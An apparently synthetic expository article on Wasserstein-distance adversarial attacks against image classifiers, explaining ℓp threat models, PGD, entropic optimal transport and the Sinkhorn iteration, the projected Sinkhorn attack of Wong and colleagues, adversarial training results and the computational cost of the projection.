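# Wasserstein-ball adversarial perturbations and the cost of Sinkhorn projections on large image datasets

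## Adversarial images and the cost of moving pixel mass

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories. An adversarial example is an image that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Most research on adversarial examples measures the alteration by how much each pixel value changed, regardless of where in the image the changes fall. Since 2019, a smaller body of work has measured it as transport, treating brightness as a material, called pixel mass, that moves between pixels. The Wasserstein distance between the two images measures how much of that mass moved and how far.

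An image shifted one pixel to the right stays fairly close to the original in Wasserstein distance, and it looks similar to the eye. But an attacker searching all images within a given Wasserstein distance of an original has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step, and much of the research since 2019 has focused on reducing the computation this takes.

### Threat models, ℓp balls and projected gradient descent

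Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image x and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the shortest vector of pixel changes r that makes the network output that label, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. They made AlexNet, an image network from 2012, classify randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" with changes that a viewer can hardly see. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

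A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a statement of which changes the attacker may make. The set of allowed changes is called the threat model, and it is usually an ℓp ball. The ℓp norm of a change δ is (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 2, this is Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, it approaches the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓp ball of radius ε around x contains every image whose difference from x has norm at most ε. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still follows this convention, describing adversarial examples in terms of a very small norm of the difference between the two inputs.

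Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the ℓ∞ ball in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier's output should not depend on changes smaller than this, but they argued that it does because many tiny changes add up. If a linear classifier has n input pixels and weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. This grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a neural network in a single step. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made one network of the time misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

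Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that step. Write L(θ, x, y) for the classifier's loss, a number that is large when a network with parameters θ gives the true label y a low probability. For an ℓ∞ ball, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss, and α sets the step size. If the step carries the image out of the allowed set, the projection Proj replaces it with the nearest allowed image in Euclidean distance, and the next step starts from there. For an ℓ2 ball, the attacker typically steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of along its signs. Only the step direction and the projection depend on the shape of the ball, so in principle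 the method works for any threat model whose projection can be computed.

PGD tries to maximize a non-concave loss, so it could get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand other gradient-based attacks. These experiments covered only ℓ∞ balls, and their results do not automatically carry over to threat models of a different shape.

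The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the threat model and E averages over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, carried out on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues used a version of this with their one-step attack and cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. With PGD as the inner attack, Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, the figure was 46%. The method multiplies the work of training, since every training image now needs a whole run of gradient steps, each with its own projection.

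### Small to the eye, large in norm

Images that look alike can be far apart in an ℓp norm, although images that are close in the norm do look alike. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) builds on this observation. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or shifting it sideways changes nearly every pixel near an edge, so the norm of the difference is large even though a viewer sees the same scene.

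The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width and height, and tried a grid of combinations. The accuracy of 2017 networks fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A 30-degree rotation is plainly visible, so the results reveal little about invisible changes, but they show that classifiers failed on images whose content no person would mistake.

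Adversarial training in an ℓ∞ ball gave almost no protection against rotations and translations. On MNIST it lowered accuracy under attack from 26% to 1.2%, and on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network reached 6%. Engstrom and colleagues also found that gradient steps on the angle and offsets often missed damaging combinations that a grid search found, so the reassuring results from the ℓ∞ experiments did not carry over to these attacks.

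Rotations and shifts make up a narrow threat model with only three parameters. Blurring, stretching and lens distortion would each need a separate model. Mądry and colleagues had already suggested research into broader notions of perceptual similarity. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) proposed the Wasserstein distance as a single measure that covers all these changes, because each of them moves brightness from a pixel to others nearby.

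In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) shifted the MNIST test images and averaged the resulting ℓ2 and Wasserstein distances. A shift of 5% of the image width gave an ℓ2 distance of 5.2 and a Wasserstein distance of 1.0. A shift of 20% gave 10.3 and 4.2. The two distances are on different scales, but their growth can be compared. Four times the shift produced about four times the Wasserstein distance but only twice the ℓ2 distance, because once the strokes of a digit have left their old positions, moving them further adds nothing to a pixel-by-pixel difference. A slight blur, with a kernel three pixels wide, produced about three fifths of the ℓ2 distance of the 5% shift but less than a third of its Wasserstein distance.

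Comparing images by transport is a much older idea than adversarial examples. Gaspard Monge posed the general problem in the eighteenth century as a question about moving piles of earth, which is why computer scientists speak of the earth mover's distance. Hu and colleagues trace its use as a perceptual measure for images to Peleg, Werman and Rom, who proposed it in a 1989 paper on changing the resolution of pictures. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas popularized it in 2000 as a way to search collections for similar images. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) presents the ℓp norm as a convenient but long-discredited proxy for visual similarity.

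The distance measure also affects what an attack looks like. An ℓ∞ attack on a digit scatters grey specks over the black background because it can change every pixel by up to the same amount. A Wasserstein attack can brighten a background pixel only by moving mass from other pixels, and moving it farther uses more of the perturbation budget, so the changes cluster along the strokes. Training a classifier against Wasserstein attacks may not make it robust to real shifts and blurs, and Hu and colleagues later tested whether it does.

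### The Wasserstein distance as a linear program

Let x and y be two images with n pixels each, scaled so that the pixel values of each add up to 1. A transport plan Π is a table with n rows and n columns. Its entry Πᵢⱼ states how much mass travels from pixel i of the first image to pixel j of the second, and the diagonal entries Πᵢᵢ hold the mass that stays where it is. A second table of the same size, the cost matrix C, gives the price Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit of mass from i to j, usually the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

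W(x, y) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, and Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = yⱼ for every j.

The row condition makes the plan ship out exactly the mass that the first image has at each pixel, and the column condition makes it deliver exactly the mass that the second image has at each pixel. These row and column totals are the plan's marginals. Both the cost and the conditions are linear in Π, so minimizing the cost is a linear program. According to *Optimal transport with f-divergence regularization and generalized Sinkhorn algorithm* (2021), the transport problem led Leonid Kantorovich to pioneer linear programming around the Second World War. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x is the set of images y with W(x, y) ≤ ε.

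A row of six pixels is enough to show how this differs from an ℓp norm. Wong and colleagues drew such a case, and the numbers are easy to work out. Put the mass on the three left-hand pixels:

x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0).

The first example shifts the picture one pixel to the right, to (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0). One valid plan moves each of the three portions by one pixel and costs 3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1. No plan costs less, because the average position of the mass moves from pixel 2 to pixel 3, so the mass must travel at least one pixel on average. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1/3, because pixels 1 and 4 each change by 1/3 and the others do not change.

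The original can also be turned grey by giving every pixel the value 1/6. Half of the mass on each left-hand pixel then has to move, and moving it three pixels to the right has a transport cost of 3 × 1/6 × 3 = 1.5. The average position moves from 2 to 3.5, so again no way of moving the mass has a lower transport cost. However, each pixel's value changes by only 1/6.

| Change to the row | Wasserstein distance | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
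|---|---|---|---|
| Shift one pixel right | 1 | 1/3 | 0.47 |
| Grey all over | 1.5 | 1/6 | 0.41 |

The shift is a smaller change than the greying under Wasserstein distance, but a larger one under either norm. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 1/4 could grey out the pattern completely but could not shift it by a pixel, while a Wasserstein attacker with a budget of 1.2 could shift it by a pixel but not grey it out.

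Shifting an entire image by one pixel corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of 1. The radius of 0.1 that Wong and colleagues highlighted for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker move a tenth of the mass by one pixel, so a one-pixel shift of the whole image lies far outside that ball. Shifts and rotations motivate the choice of this measure, but they do not describe what an attacker can do at the radii in use.

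### Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn iteration

The table Π has n² entries. For an MNIST image, with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, that comes to 614,656 unknowns. Exact algorithms for the linear program need time that grows at least as fast as n³ log n when the cost matrix has no special structure, as Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, pointed out. On the machines of that year a single distance between two histograms with a few hundred entries could take more than a few seconds. Cuturi's remedy was to change the problem a little. He subtracted from the transport cost a multiple of the plan's entropy:

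minimise Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − γ H(Π), where H(Π) = −Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ,

with the same row and column conditions as before. Entropy is high when a plan spreads its mass over many routes and low when it uses only a few. The strength γ sets how much spreading is worth. This is entropic regularisation.

One benefit of the entropy term is that it makes the optimal plan unique. In the shifted row of six pixels, moving three portions by one pixel each costs 1, and so does leaving two of them in place and moving the first portion three pixels, from pixel 1 to pixel 4. Any plan that never moves mass to the left costs the same, so without the entropy term the linear program has infinitely many optimal plans.

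The greater benefit is the form that this one plan takes. Give each row condition a multiplier fᵢ and each column condition a multiplier gⱼ, in the usual way for optimisation under constraints, and set the derivative with respect to Πᵢⱼ to zero:

Cᵢⱼ + γ(log Πᵢⱼ + 1) − fᵢ − gⱼ = 0.

Solving for Πᵢⱼ gives

Πᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/γ).

Here uᵢ depends only on the row and vⱼ only on the column. The matrix K is known from the start, with entries near 1 where the transport cost is low and near 0 where it is high. Only the scaling factors u and v remain to be found, which for an MNIST image means finding 1,568 numbers instead of 614,656.

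The Sinkhorn iteration, which takes its name from Richard Sinkhorn's work on rescaling matrices in the 1960s, finds them by correcting rows and columns in turn:

1. Set every vⱼ to 1.
2. Set uᵢ = xᵢ / (Kv)ᵢ for every i. All row sums are now right.
3. Set vⱼ = yⱼ / (Kᵀu)ⱼ for every j. All column sums are now right, and the row sums are slightly off again.
4. Go back to step 2 until the row sums are close enough.

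The Sinkhorn iteration can be followed by hand with two pixels. Let x = (0.75, 0.25) and y = (0.5, 0.5), with a cost of 1 per unit of mass moved between the pixels. The exact optimal plan moves 0.25 from the first pixel to the second, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.25. Setting γ = 1/ln 4, about 0.72, makes exp(−1/γ) equal to 1/4, so the matrix K has 1 on its diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. With v = (1, 1), each row of K sums to 1.25, so the first update gives u = (0.75/1.25, 0.25/1.25) = (0.6, 0.2). Multiplying the rows of K by these factors gives the first line of the table below.

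| After | Π₁₁ | Π₁₂ | Π₂₁ | Π₂₂ | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row step 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.650, 0.350 |
| Column step 1 | 0.462 | 0.214 | 0.038 | 0.286 | 0.676, 0.324 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Row step 2 | 0.512 | 0.238 | 0.030 | 0.220 | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.542, 0.458 |
| Column step 2 | 0.473 | 0.260 | 0.027 | 0.240 | 0.732, 0.268 | 0.500, 0.500 |
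| Limit | 0.476 | 0.274 | 0.024 | 0.226 | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.500, 0.500 |

Each round shrinks the remaining error to less than a quarter of its previous size, and after four rounds the row sums are within 0.001 of their targets. The limiting plan has a transport cost of 0.299, compared with a minimum of 0.25. It sends 0.274 to the right and 0.024 back to the left, an unnecessary exchange that the entropy term favors.

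A smaller γ reduces this waste but slows the iteration. With γ = 1/ln 10, about 0.43, the limiting plan has a transport cost of 0.260, but the row sums need six rounds to get as close to their targets. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes the same tradeoff in general terms. A small γ sharpens the plan but makes the entries of K more extreme, so the scaling converges more slowly.

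Each round requires only multiplications by K, which take on the order of n² operations and run efficiently on graphics processors. In Cuturi's timings on random histograms, the iteration ran more than 100,000 times faster than the exact solvers of 2013 in high dimensions, although it stopped at a loose tolerance of 0.01. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet, 2017) later proved that the method approximates the true transport distance in time nearly proportional to n², the size of the cost matrix. By the bounds that Peyré reports, however, halving the permitted error can take about four times as many iterations.

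On pairs of MNIST digits, Cuturi's regularised values stayed about 10% above the exact distances even with weak regularisation. He did not see this as a fault, because a digit classifier built on the regularised distance made fewer errors than one built on the exact distance. The overestimate matters more in a threat model, where the radius limits how far an attacker can perturb an image. An attacker who measures perturbations with an overestimate will stay within the radius but leave part of it unused.

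### Computing a distance and projecting onto a ball

PGD does not ask how far apart two images are. After each gradient step it holds an image w that may lie outside the allowed set, and it needs the allowed image nearest to w. For the two common norms a formula gives the answer at once. In an ℓ∞ ball around x, the projection clips every pixel separately to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. In an ℓ2 ball, a point w outside the ball slides along the straight line towards x until it reaches the surface:

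z = x + ε (w − x) / ‖w − x‖₂.

Both take about as long as reading the image once.

The Wasserstein ball has no such formula. Wong and colleagues write its projection as an optimisation over the new image z and a transport plan together:

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² over z and Π ≥ 0,

subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every j, and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε.

Computing a Wasserstein distance means minimising the transport cost between two known images. In the projection, only the first marginal, x, is known. The task is to find the second marginal, z, that minimises the squared Euclidean distance from w while keeping the transport cost within a limit. This is a quadratic program with n² + n unknowns. The plain Sinkhorn iteration cannot solve it because its column step needs z, which is not yet known.

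The six pixels make the difference concrete. Suppose that a gradient step has turned the row uniformly grey, so that w has 1/6 everywhere, and that the Wasserstein radius is 1/3. The distance from x to w is 1.5. That number reveals that w lies outside the ball and gives no hint of where the nearest allowed image is. The answer turns out to be a ramp:

z = (5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15, 1/15, 0).

At the nearest point, moving a little more mass one pixel to the right must reduce the distance to the grey row equally at every border that mass crosses. Otherwise, the attacker could get closer with the same budget by moving mass across a different border. This condition makes the steps between neighbouring pixels equal, here 1/15 each. An ℓ∞ projection of the same grey row, with radius 1/15, gives (4/15, 4/15, 4/15, 1/15, 1/15, 1/15). Each of these values depends on only one pixel of x and the corresponding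 pixel of w, whereas each value in the ramp depends on the pixel's position and all the other pixels.

In a single row of pixels, mass can only move left or right, so the best way to move it can be worked out by hand. In a two-dimensional image, mass can take many routes between many pairs of pixels, and a computer has to search for the best combination. A general-purpose solver for quadratic programs could do this, but Wong and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation because PGD needs a new projection at every step. So they added an entropy term to the projection problem as well and modified the Sinkhorn iteration to match. They called this method projected Sinkhorn.

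## The first Wasserstein attack: projected Sinkhorn, 2019

Wong and colleagues presented projected Sinkhorn at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019, along with attacks on networks from that year and a first attempt at a defence. The method approximates the nearest point in the Wasserstein ball, which takes less computation than finding it exactly.

### The entropy term and the dual problem

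The exact projection minimises ½‖w − z‖₂², where w is the image after a gradient step, under conditions on the plan's row totals, column totals and transport cost. Wong and colleagues kept all of these conditions and changed only the quantity to minimise:

minimise (λ/2)‖w − z‖₂² + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ.

The second term is the plan's negative entropy. The constant λ sets the weight of closeness to w relative to spreading the mass over many routes. A large λ therefore means weak regularisation, and dividing the expression by λ gives the form with regularisation strength γ = 1/λ.

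The next step is to attach a multiplier to each condition: αᵢ for the total of row i, βⱼ for the total of column j, and ψ ≥ 0 for the limit on the transport cost. Setting the derivative with respect to Πᵢⱼ to zero gives

log Πᵢⱼ + 1 + ψCᵢⱼ − αᵢ − βⱼ = 0, so Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ).

Doing the same for zⱼ gives

λ(zⱼ − wⱼ) + βⱼ = 0, so zⱼ = wⱼ − βⱼ/λ.

The plan has the same form as in the ordinary Sinkhorn iteration, a fixed pattern multiplied by one factor per row and one per column. In the ordinary iteration, the user chooses the number that multiplies the costs inside the exponential. Here the algorithm has to find that number, ψ, because the right value depends on ε. The second formula also shows that β divided by λ is the amount by which the projected image falls short of w at pixel j.

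Substituting both formulas back leaves a function of the multipliers alone:

g(α, β, ψ) = −‖β‖₂²/(2λ) − ψε + Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼwⱼ − Σᵢⱼ exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ).

Maximising g is the dual problem, and its solution yields the solution of the original problem. For an MNIST image, the dual has 1,569 unknowns, compared with 615,440 for z and Π together. Because g is concave, every local maximum is also a global maximum. Wong and colleagues maximise g over one block of variables at a time, first α, then β, then ψ.

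### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm starts with every αᵢ and βⱼ at log(1/n) and with ψ = 1. Each round then goes through four steps:

1. Compute the matrix Kᵢⱼ = exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) for the current ψ.
2. Set αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ exp(βⱼ) for every i.
3. Set βⱼ = λwⱼ − W(λ exp(λwⱼ) Σᵢ exp(αᵢ)Kᵢⱼ) for every j, where W is the Lambert W function.
4. Move ψ by one Newton step.

When the rounds have converged, the projected image is z = w − β/λ.

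Step 2 is the row step of the ordinary Sinkhorn iteration, with uᵢ = exp(αᵢ) and vⱼ = exp(βⱼ). A black pixel has xᵢ = 0, so uᵢ is zero and no mass leaves the pixel.

The column step needs more work, because its target is the unknown pixel zⱼ. Write sⱼ = Σᵢ exp(αᵢ)Kᵢⱼ for the total of column j before its own scaling. The derivative of g with respect to βⱼ is zero when

wⱼ − βⱼ/λ = sⱼ exp(βⱼ).

The left side is the projected pixel, and the right side is the mass the plan delivers to that pixel. Raising βⱼ lowers one and raises the other, so they are equal at exactly one value of βⱼ. Because βⱼ appears both on its own and inside an exponential, logarithms and arithmetic alone can't isolate it.

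The Lambert W function solves equations of this kind. For a non-negative number a, W(a) is the number y that satisfies y exp(y) = a. So W(0) = 0 and W(e) = 1, and for large a it grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm. Substituting y = λzⱼ turns the column condition into y exp(y) = λsⱼ exp(λwⱼ), which gives the update in step 3. It also gives zⱼ = W(λsⱼ exp(λwⱼ))/λ, which is never negative.

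Suppose the gradient step leaves a pixel at wⱼ = 0.5, while the unscaled plan would deliver sⱼ = 0.3. With λ = 10, the argument of W is 3e⁵, about 445, and W(445) is about 4.58. The updated pixel is therefore 0.458. The column factor exp(βⱼ) is about 1.53, which raises the amount delivered from 0.3 to 0.458 as well. With λ = 1, the updated pixel would be 0.349, much closer to the 0.3 that the unscaled plan delivers.

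Step 4 adjusts the price of transport. The slope of g in ψ is the current plan's cost minus the budget, and its second derivative is −Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ². Newton's method divides one by the other:

ψ ← ψ + t (Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε) / Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

The factor t starts at 1, and the algorithm halves it as often as needed to keep ψ nonnegative. If a plan moves 0.27 units of mass by one pixel while ε is 0.1, a full step raises ψ by 0.17/0.27, about 0.63. This shrinks the off-diagonal entries of the next matrix K, most of all for long moves, and so lowers the plan's transport cost. If the transport cost is below ε, ψ falls and those entries grow again, which allows longer moves.

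In the master's thesis *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wu (2020) reran the attack with the original settings and reported that Wong and colleagues stopped the rounds when the dual value changed by less than about one part in ten thousand. The number of rounds needed depends on λ, and no one had worked out the exact rate of convergence by then.

### An approximate answer inside the exact ball

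If an approximate projection put an image slightly outside the ball, a successful attack would give no evidence about robustness within the ball. Wong and colleagues argued that their approximation cannot do this, because the entropy term appears only in the objective and leaves the conditions on Π unchanged. Any image z that the regularised problem accepts comes with a plan that turns x into z at a cost of at most ε. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest such plan, so it cannot exceed ε either. The projection therefore returns an image inside the ball, though it may not be the one nearest to w.

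Strictly, this holds only for a fully converged solution, and in practice the algorithm stops a little earlier. Wu measured the actual distances for the first 100 MNIST test images with a linear-programming solver. With a radius of 0.5 and λ = 1000, every attacked image lay within the ball, but the average distance from the original was 0.11, a little over a fifth of the allowed distance.

Two pixels are enough to show where the rest goes. Take x = (0.75, 0.25) again, with a cost of 1 for moving a unit of mass between the pixels. Suppose that a gradient step has produced w = (0.5, 0.5) and that the radius is 0.1. The exact projection moves 0.1 to the right and stops at (0.65, 0.35). The regularised projection gives these results:

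| λ | Moved right | Moved left | Projected image | Wasserstein distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.015 | (0.679, 0.321) | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.002 | (0.653, 0.347) | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.000 | (0.650, 0.350) | 0.100 |
| Exact | 0.100 | 0 | (0.650, 0.350) | 0.100 |

Every plan in the table has a total transport cost of 0.1. At λ = 1, part of that cost comes from moving some mass left and other mass right. These movements cancel in the image, but both count toward the cost. A plan with a lower cost could produce the same image, so the image's true Wasserstein distance from x is only 0.071.

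The entropy term distorts the result more when w already lies inside the ball, where an exact projection would leave it unchanged. Even if w equals x, the regularised projection blurs the image, returning (0.706, 0.294) with λ = 1 and (0.730, 0.270) with λ = 10.

λ = 10 is nearly enough for two pixels in the table, but λ = 1000 is far too small for a digit with 784. Wu's explanation is that the two terms of the objective scale differently with the number of pixels. For a uniform image with mass 1, a plan that leaves everything in place has an entropy of ln n, or 6.7 for n = 784. With γ = 0.001 its contribution to the objective has a size of 0.0067. Half the squared length of the whole uniform image is only 0.0006. So the entropy term can easily outweigh the term that is supposed to keep z close to w, and the imbalance gets worse as images get larger.

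This problem affects every step of PGD. Wu and colleagues found that with small steps the projection kept pulling the image back towards the centre of the ball, so the attack hardly progressed. Wong and colleagues used a large step, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign before each projection.

### Attacks on the networks of 2019

The attacks in the 2019 paper targeted a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNet18, a standard 18-layer residual network, for CIFAR-10. The cost of moving mass was the Euclidean distance between pixel positions. To keep the computation manageable, Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a 5 × 5 window around each pixel and, in colour images, only within its own colour channel. They set λ to 1000 for MNIST and 3000 for CIFAR-10. After projecting, they clipped pixel values to the permitted range. Hu and colleagues later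 showed that this shortcut was unsafe, as was the paper's neglect of overall brightness.

Each attack began with a small ball and enlarged it every few PGD steps until the network's prediction changed or the steps ran out. The radius at which the attack succeeded was recorded as the image's breaking point, and sorting the images by this radius gave a curve of accuracy against ε from a single run per image. The breaking point is an upper limit on the smallest radius at which an attack can succeed, because the image may have a closer adversarial example that the search missed, and the example it did find usually lies well inside the recorded radius.

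On MNIST, the attack fooled the standard network on 50% of the images at ε = 0.5 and reduced its accuracy to 4% at ε = 1. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ResNet18's accuracy from 94.7% on unaltered test images to 3% at ε = 0.1.

Wong and colleagues also attacked networks with some form of protection. One kind carried a certificate against ℓ∞ perturbations, obtained by an earlier training method that bounds how far any small change to the pixels can alter the network's output. Another, for MNIST only, rounded every pixel to black or white before classifying the image, which removes faint changes in brightness. The table published with their code in *Wasserstein Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) compares these networks with ones that the team trained against its own attack:

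| Network | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 3% | 99% | 4% |
| ℓ∞-certified | 66% | 61% | 98% | 48% |
| Rounded to black or white | – | – | 99% | 14% |
| Trained on Wasserstein attacks | 81% | 76% | 97% | 86% |

Rounding did little to protect the MNIST network because a Wasserstein attacker can move enough mass onto a grey pixel at the edge of a stroke to push it over the threshold.

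The ℓ∞-certified networks did much better than one might expect from Engstrom and colleagues' finding that adversarial training in an ℓ∞ ball gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein attack reduced the certified network's accuracy by only 5 points, from 66% to 61%, though the network had much less accuracy to lose. The form of the attack probably also explains some of this resistance, because a plan that spreads mass evenly over neighbouring pixels changes each of them by a small amount, and ℓ∞ defences prepare a network for small changes to many pixels. The 61% is a result against one attack, and the ℓ∞ certificate gives no guarantee for the Wasserstein ball.

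Wong and colleagues observed that their perturbations followed a digit's strokes, and took this as a sign that the new threat model reflects the content of an image. The pattern is partly due to the transport cost of moving mass over a distance.

The entropy term accounts for much of the rest. Wu describes how a strongly regularised plan spreads each pixel's mass over its neighbours. Where brightness is uniform, the mass leaving a pixel nearly equals the mass arriving. At an edge, more mass flows from the bright side to the dark side than comes back, so the perturbation traces the outlines in the image. With weak regularisation, Wu and colleagues obtained perturbations that changed only a few pixels and traced no outlines. They could bring the outlines back by strengthening the entropy term.

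### The choice of λ and of the cost

In an appendix, Wong and colleagues varied λ from 1 to 1000 on MNIST. At 1 and 10, the projection blurred the digits so heavily that the attack found no adversarial examples, and at 100 it found hardly any. At the larger values, the digits were less blurred and the attack succeeded at smaller radii. The two-pixel table shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. When λ is small, the budget goes into spreading mass around instead of moving it where it raises the classifier's loss.

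Numerical overflow limits how large λ can be, even though the experiment seems to favor values far above 1000. The column step contains exp(λwⱼ), which soon exceeds the largest number that a graphics processor can store in its usual format as λ grows. Wu and colleagues raised λ to look for a stronger attack. On MNIST the attack still ran at 1500 but failed numerically at 2000, and on CIFAR-10 it ran at 10,000 but failed at 20,000. Larger values also slowed it down. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising λ from 1000 to 1500 increased the average number of rounds per projection from 92 to 110, and on CIFAR-10 raising it from 3000 to 10,000 increased the average from 33 to 79.

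The regularisation strength was therefore a compromise between the accuracy of the projection and the amount of computation, and the setting of 3000 for CIFAR-10 made the projection much less accurate than it could have been. In the same tests, at a radius of 0.005, the attack reduced a standard network's accuracy to 85.7% when λ was 3000 and reduced the same network's accuracy to 65.6% when λ was 10,000. The accuracies under attack in the 2019 results therefore depend on λ as well as on the network.

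The appendix also varied the transport cost. In the main experiments, the cost of moving a unit of mass between two pixels was the distance d between them, but it can instead be dᵖ, with an exponent p above 1. Moving a unit one pixel horizontally or vertically has a cost of 1 for any p. For p = 1, 2 and 5, the cost is 1.41, 2 and 5.66 for a diagonal move, and 2, 4 and 32 for a straight move of two pixels. Higher exponents therefore push the transport plan towards moving mass to the four nearest neighbours.

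Wong and colleagues tried values of the exponent p from 1 to 5. As p rose, the adversarial digits looked more blocky, with larger amounts of mass moving at more pixels, which offset some of the blur at low λ. The radius at which the attack succeeded also rose, but the same movement of mass costs more under a higher exponent, so the increase does not mean the network was harder to fool. Radii are comparable only between experiments that use the same cost. The main results use p = 1, under which a two-pixel move costs the same as two one-pixel moves.

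### Training on Wasserstein adversarial examples

The last row of the comparison comes from adversarial training on images generated by an attack that uses projected Sinkhorn. Such training usually requires choosing a radius big enough to teach the network about larger perturbations, but not so big that training may stall. Wong and colleagues instead let the radius vary from image to image.

For each MNIST training image, the attack began at ε = 0.1 and multiplied the radius by 1.4 after every five PGD steps. It stopped when the network misclassified the image, or after 50 steps, by which time the radius had reached 2.1. On CIFAR-10, the radius began at 0.01 and grew by a factor of 1.5 each time, up to 0.38. Training therefore used smaller perturbations for images that were easier to attack. Early in training, most images should be misclassified at a small radius, and the perturbations should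 grow as the network improves.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 76% accuracy at ε = 0.1, compared with 3% for the standard ResNet18. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 80.7%, 14 points below the standard network. The tradeoff was much better on MNIST, where the training lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by about 2 points and raised accuracy at ε = 1 from 4% to 86%.

These figures measure robustness to the attack used in training, which rarely came near the boundary of the ball. Hu and colleagues, among others, broke the trained networks with stronger attacks in 2020. Wong and colleagues had also tried to find a guarantee that did not depend on any particular attack, by computing bounds on the network's output layer by layer, but the bounds were too loose to certify anything useful.

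Adversarial training also multiplied the computation needed for projection. One training image could require 50 PGD steps, each followed by a projection, and the released code allows up to 50 Sinkhorn rounds per projection by default. At those limits, one pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 125 million Sinkhorn rounds.

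## Why the projection is expensive on large images and datasets

A full training run makes many passes over the dataset, called epochs, and attacks every training image again in each one. The total number of Sinkhorn rounds is therefore the product of four nested loops:

epochs × images × PGD steps × rounds per projection.

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues found that a projection typically converged in 30 to 40 rounds. Hu and colleagues later trained networks against a stronger attack for 200 epochs on the same dataset. With 50,000 training images and the full 50 steps for each, 200 epochs would require 15 to 20 billion of Wong's rounds.

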